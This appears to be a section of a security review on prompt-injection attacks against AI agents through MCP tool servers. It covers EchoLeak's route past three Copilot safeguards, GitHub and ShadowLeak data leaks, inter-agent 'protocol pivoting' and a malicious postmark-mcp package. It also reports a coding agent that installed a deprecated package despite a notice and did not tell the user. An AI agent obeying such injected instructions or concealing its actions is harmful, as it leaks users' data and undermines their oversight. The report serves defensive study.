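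Some of the sanitizer's rules match the wording of AgentDojo's standard attack, which gave it an advantage in this test. But even without the sanitizer, the recipient check stopped every attack on the smaller Qwen3 model. Attacks written by a model trained with reinforcement learning succeeded 0.6% of the time against SPILLWAY and 56.8% of the time without a defence. That attacker couldn't adapt to SPILLWAY's responses, so this wasn't a fully adaptive test.

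The check is only as reliable as the fields it reads. Lim and colleagues exclude tool providers that put attacker-chosen values into identity fields. Suppose a contacts tool collects addresses from message bodies and returns them as participants. A stranger could then get an address into a trusted field by typing it in an email. If the agent read the list of participants but not the email, SPILLWAY would treat that address like any other contact. A tool developer could cause this by mistake or deliberately, even with SPILLWAY's own code working as designed.

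SPILLWAY classifies tools as reading or writing by checking their names against fixed lists of verbs, and finds recipients by checking argument names against similar lists. A tool that sends data could escape the check if its name suggests that it only reads. Lim and colleagues note that new sets of tools need declared roles, so someone has to describe each tool accurately before the defence can work.

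Accurate fields still leave a gap for email, because a stranger's own address is a genuine sender address. Lim and colleagues tested this with 126 attacks sent from the attacker's address, and only one succeeded against the undefended agent. In that case, the recipient check alone refused the email because the message body repeated the attacker's address. With the sanitizer added, the agent never tried to send the email, but one case is very little evidence. If a stranger asked the assistant to reply with the bank letters but didn't write the address in the body, the reply would apparently pass the recipient check. The sanitizer might remove the request, but if it didn't, only the model's own resistance or a separate rule about private documents could stop the letters from being sent.

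## Failures in deployed systems and what was at fault

When a deployed system fails, someone has to work out whether the fault was in the tool, the agent or both, whereas researchers who build a benchmark decide in advance whether its tools work. Most published cases are demonstrations by researchers, with no known victims. Of the cases described here in detail, only the postmark-mcp package is reported to have stolen data from real users, and nobody has established how many users were affected.

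### Hostile content through working tools

GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent read issues and files in a user's repositories and propose changes to them. Anyone can file an issue on a public repository. For Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner filed a hostile issue on the public repository of a test account that also had private repositories. They then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent read the hostile issue, fetched data from the private repositories and put it in a pull request (a proposed change) on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The leaked data included the user's salary and plans to move to South America.

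The server worked correctly. It returned the issue, opened files the user's credential gave access to and created the pull request. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call by default, but Milanta and Beurer-Kellner note that many users choose "Always Allow". According to DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, developers can avoid the leak by carefully checking what the agent does.

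Milanta and Beurer-Kellner argue that GitHub can't solve the problem by patching its server. They recommend limiting the agent to one repository per session with a rule enforced outside the model, and their company offered software for this. The rule would have stopped this leak. It would also block any task that needs two repositories, and hostile text in a repository could still cause the agent to change that repository.

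Other services that accept text from outsiders have the same weakness. Willison, in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, describes a June 2025 demonstration against Atlassian's MCP server. An outsider files a support ticket, an employee's agent processes it with the employee's permissions, and internal data ends up in the ticket, where the outsider can read it. A June 2026 entry in a list by the security vendor PolicyLayer describes a similar attack on coding agents through Sentry, which collects error reports from websites. The credential for submitting an error report is public by design, so anyone can write text that these agents will read.

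EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a publicly listed security flaw, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's mail and files. Researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Copilot leak private data when the user later asked it an ordinary question. Copilot couldn't send email, so the attack relied on how its answers were displayed. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that the answer included an image whose web address contained the private data. The user's program fetched the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker.

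Microsoft had three safeguards that should have prevented this, and the attack got past each one:

- A classifier looked for hostile instructions, but the email read like an ordinary business request.
- A filter removed outside links from answers, but missed one way of writing them.
- A list restricted which sites images could come from, but it included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address on request.

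New wording could fool the classifier again, but the other two failures were mistakes in ordinary code and settings, which engineers can correct. Retrieval worked as intended, so the fault was in the agent's design and the software around the model. The Teams service also shows that an allow-list can fail if one permitted site forwards requests, because an attacker can reach any other site through it.

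Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the details became public. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips that kind of link and embedded images from outside content, and customers can reportedly keep external messages out of some of its answers. They call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production system, but they report no evidence that anyone used it outside the researchers' tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5.

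The same paper describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to Gmail. An email contained hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing the data. The request came from the service's own servers, so the user's browser and employer might have had no record of it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August, with no known victims. In August 2026, Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) claimed that encrypted instructions, which Grok decrypted in its own sandbox, had caused it to leak entire chat histories.

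### Three flaws in Anthropic's Git server

Git is a program that records versions of files in a repository, and Anthropic's mcp-server-git lets agents use it. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes three missing checks:

| Flaw | What the server failed to check | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143 | Where the agent creates a new repository | Turn a folder of private files into a repository and read them into the model's context |
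| CVE-2025-68144 | Whether an argument is really a command option | Overwrite a file |
| CVE-2025-68145 | Whether the requested repository is the configured one | Use any repository on the computer |

The server was clearly faulty. A user could configure it for one repository, but it never checked the path in each call against that setting. A tester could find this mistake by requesting a different path, without using a language model.

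An attacker usually can't call the server directly, however. The hostile text first has to reach the model, for example in a project's README file. The model then has to follow it and make a call with harmful arguments, and the server has to accept that call. The damage also depends on the agent's other tools. On its own, the Git server could expose private files to the model but couldn't send them out. When the agent could also write files, for example through Anthropic's filesystem server, Cyata could run code on the user's computer.

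According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), the fix made the server reject arguments that begin with a hyphen and check that the rest refer to something in the repository. These checks work regardless of why the model made the call. But the server will still accept a permitted call that the user didn't want, such as one that commits a harmful change to the configured repository.

Cyata reported the path problem on 24 June 2025, and the report was classed as merely informative the next day. In July, Cyata sent a second report that included code execution. Anthropic accepted it in September and published the CVEs on 17 December. The Hacker News (2026) lists two fixed versions, 2025.9.25 and 2025.12.18, and gives CVE-2025-68143 a severity of 8.8 out of 10.

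### Faulty servers found in late 2026

In October 2026, Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, described attacks that spread from one agent to another. The first agent reads a hostile instruction and passes it to a second agent as a normal task. The second agent carries it out because it trusts internal agents. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026) reports that some of these attacks led to server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker gets a server to contact internal systems that outsiders can't reach.

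The most serious flaw in the report, rated 8 out of 10 for severity, was in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases. The server could follow a redirect to an internal address without properly checking the destination. Google fixed it by blocking unsafe addresses and adding lists of permitted ones. A flaw in a Rapid7 tool, CVE-2026-97228, scored 2.7. *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA* also names JPMorgan Chase, the French government's digital directorate and the US federal government among those that acknowledged vulnerabilities. It describes the attacks as proofs of concept. Mohiuddin calls the method "protocol pivoting", but Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec considers it a form of prompt injection.

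Sometimes the agent itself chooses a faulty tool. The security company Glow Labs examined coding sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested an outdated MCP server. In 98% of them, the agent had apparently taken the name from its model's training data, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026). Glow Labs looked only at such sessions, so the figure doesn't show how often agents choose outdated servers.

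Four of the flaws in these servers are severe. The worst is in a server for controlling a web browser, where injected text can make the agent run any command on the computer. The user has approved only web browsing, but the harness allows the command under the same permission. The maintainers archived the server in May 2025 and won't repair it. Glow Labs has found no attacks that use the flaw.

A harness could refuse such servers or warn the user, but each harness maker would have to add this separately. Asking the agent to look up the package first isn't reliable. In one session, the agent received a notice that the package was deprecated, installed it anyway and didn't tell the user.

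### Malicious packages and servers

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email. Someone copied the code of its MCP server and published it on npm, a public library of software packages, as `postmark-mcp`. According to Koi, the security company that found the problem, the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the package author's server.

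The agent received no hostile instruction. The tool added a second recipient after the agent called it, so a harness rule about recipients would have covered only the intended one. A user who kept an earlier version of the tool would have been safe.

Postmark confirmed that the package had stolen users' emails and that the company had no connection with it. The number of victims is much less certain. Koi assumed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads came from different active organizations, each sending 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. But one organization can download a package many times. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports just over 1,643 downloads in total and dates the malicious version to 17 September 2025. The author removed the package from npm, but this didn't remove it from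 computers where it was already installed.

In Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration, the agent's builder could have stopped the leak. The malicious server changed the description of its "fact of the day" tool to redirect messages sent through the legitimate WhatsApp server. The stolen message history went out in an ordinary `send_message` call, which a rule in the agent's harness restricting recipients could have blocked. Willison recommends that client programs show users each tool's description and alert them if it changes. He also notes that in Cursor, the stolen data was out of view past the edge of the confirmation window.

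Fixing a server's version doesn't necessarily fix the versions of the packages it depends on. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) reports on a server that researchers at the security company Corelight had set to a fixed release. Over five weeks it ran with 15 different sets of supporting packages, because the launcher kept downloading newer ones. Such automatic downloads are a security risk because packages can be compromised. In June 2026, a worm infected MCP-themed packages and tried to steal the keys of AI coding assistants. Corelight then froze every package on five servers and started them 457 times in two weeks, and the packages didn't change. But frozen packages also miss security fixes, so someone has to keep reviewing them.

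### The dispute over STDIO

An MCP client can connect to a server through STDIO, where the client runs a command from its configuration to start the server on the same computer. In April 2026 the security company OX Security claimed that this design was a vulnerability. Its researchers had found that GPT Researcher, a research agent, let users supply the command. Any command would run, even one that didn't start an MCP server.

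Anthropic called this "expected behavior". ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports the company as saying that the attack requires a file change that the user can approve or deny. Anthropic later updated its security policy to recommend caution with STDIO and to make developers responsible for securing their code. OX Security replied that tens of thousands of developers can't each be expected to discover and fix the same danger. The researchers reported running commands on six companies' live services and helping to patch many projects.

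Anthropic's answer is reasonable when the user chooses the command and runs it on their own computer. It doesn't cover a website that accepts a command from a visitor and runs it on the company's server. In that case the website's developers made a mistake, but safer defaults in the official code could have made it less likely. The two sides disagree mainly about who is responsible for preventing such mistakes.

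The dispute concerns returned tool data only when hostile text can influence the configuration. PolicyLayer lists an example in Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that silently read a configuration file from a repository and started the servers the file named without asking the user for approval (CVE-2026-12957). Whoever wrote the repository could choose the command used to start them.

### The main cases compared

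| Case | What the tool did | What the agent could do | Where the fix was made | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP, May 2025 | Worked correctly | Read private repositories and write to a public one | No server patch possible; limits on the agent recommended | None, demonstration |
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Retrieved mail and files correctly | Read private data and show answers that loaded outside images | Microsoft's service | None known |
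| ShadowLeak, 2025 | Returned email correctly | Read mail and visit websites | The hosted service | None known |
| mcp-server-git, 2025 | Accepted forbidden paths and options | Call Git and often write files | The server | None reported |
| Google's MCP Toolbox, 2026 | Followed redirects to internal addresses | Send requests through the server | The server | None reported |
| Archived browser server, 2026 | Ran commands when it should have opened a browser | Control a browser | Nowhere | None known |
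| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | Secretly copied every email | Send the user's email | The author removed the package, but installed copies remained | Yes, number unknown |
| WhatsApp, April 2025 | The malicious server changed its description; the WhatsApp server worked correctly | Read and send messages | Changes to client programs recommended | None, demonstration |
| STDIO, April 2026 (disputed) | Ran whatever command it received | Start servers from a configuration | Individual projects; Anthropic changed its security policy | None reported |

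### Scans of MCP servers

Scans cover far more servers than case reports do, but they don't count failures. Kale reports that in April 2026 the internet-scanning company Censys found 12,520 MCP services exposed to the public internet, which may or may not have a flaw. OX Security's estimate of up to 200,000 servers at risk from STDIO isn't a count of successful attacks either. Corelight reviewed 35 servers and found that 23 had installation instructions that would download unfixed packages, but it chose the 35 from two vendors' catalogues and its own laboratory.

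OX Security also scanned 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of flagged MCP servers, and code that ran during installation or loading in 16%. These are percentages of the servers the scan marked as suspicious, not of all the servers scanned.

The scan also found that 82% of the malicious servers were already malicious in the first version it observed. If that figure is typical, most malicious servers don't start out harmless as postmark-mcp did, so keeping an old version wouldn't protect against them. The scan found that 67% ran on the publisher's own computers, so users couldn't check their code.

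### Six recurring kinds of vulnerability

Mohiuddin also wrote an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that publishes many internet standards. Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, describes six kinds of vulnerability:

| Vulnerability | What the server does wrong |
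|---|---|
| Request forgery (SSRF) | Fetches internal addresses for an attacker |
| Excessive permissions | Gives access to more files than it needs to |
| Exposure to prompt injection | Returns outside text without sanitizing it |
| Lifecycle bypass | Lists its tools before the connection is properly set up |
| Information leakage | Reveals internal details in error messages |
| Missing authentication | Answers calls without checking who made them |

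Five of these are ordinary software faults. The third counts the hostile email as a server vulnerability, even though a correct mail tool has to return it, so whether an incident counts as a tool fault can depend on the definition. The fourth may matter less now, since the July 2026 version of MCP removed the initial handshake that faulty servers were skipping.

There is little evidence of how common these faults are. Syed cites public reports of SSRF in one server that fetches web pages and another that controls a browser. His own scanner found the faults in test servers built to contain them, but he hasn't validated the scanner on deployed servers. He also cites *MCPTox* as evidence, but that study tested how models react to poisoned tools, not whether genuine servers have these six faults.

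Syed's recommendations are more useful than his evidence of how common the problems are. To prevent SSRF, he recommends that a server check the actual destination when it connects and again after every redirect. An earlier check isn't enough, because a web address can point to a safe computer during the check and an internal one a moment later. He also recommends limiting the server's network access separately, in case the check fails.

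### Injection attempts on the public web

Google researchers searched for hostile instructions in Common Crawl, an archive that collects 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. They first looked for common prompt injection phrases. Most of these initial matches were harmless, such as articles explaining the technique. Gemini then classified the matches, and people reviewed the results.

Many of the real attempts were pranks or tried to make AI assistants recommend a business. Others tried to keep agents away from a site, including one that sent them to a page that never finished loading. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but these were simple and often looked like experiments. The number of malicious attempts grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

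The search also missed some of the most important material, because Common Crawl excludes most social media and doesn't contain private email. An attack written like an ordinary business message, as EchoLeak was, might not contain any of the search phrases. The results measure what people put on web pages and don't show whether any agent obeyed.

There is some evidence of more serious attempts. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments.

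### Why case counts can't divide the risk

The number of cases in the table does not measure the share of risk due to agents or tools, because companies decide which problems to acknowledge and publish. Cyata's first report on the Git server was initially not treated as a vulnerability. Glow Labs' report was closed as out of scope, and its four flaws have no CVE numbers.

Hosted services create another gap in the public record, because a company can fix a flaw without its customers doing anything. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw described in *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* and published it only for "further transparency". It gives the same reason for publishing another Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-42824. A company without this policy could fix similar flaws without disclosing them.

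Many of the researchers who publish these failures work for companies that sell security products. They have a reason to look for problems their products can detect and to publish the most alarming ones. The published cases therefore aren't a random sample of failures, though the findings may still be correct.

Any tally of failures also depends on what counts as one failure. The Git server has three CVEs for one piece of software, while the GitHub demonstration is one case that could apply to any agent with the same access. The Git attacks needed a fault in both the tool and the agent, so assigning them only to the tool would hide the agent's part. Assigning half to each would be arbitrary, since fixing either fault could have stopped the attack.

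Successful attacks can go unnoticed. The EchoLeak email contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, and ShadowLeak might have left no trace on the user's computer. A hidden recipient in an email log is easier to find. Even a complete list of incidents would not be enough to calculate the risk per agent, which also depends on how many agents were exposed and how often they read outside text.
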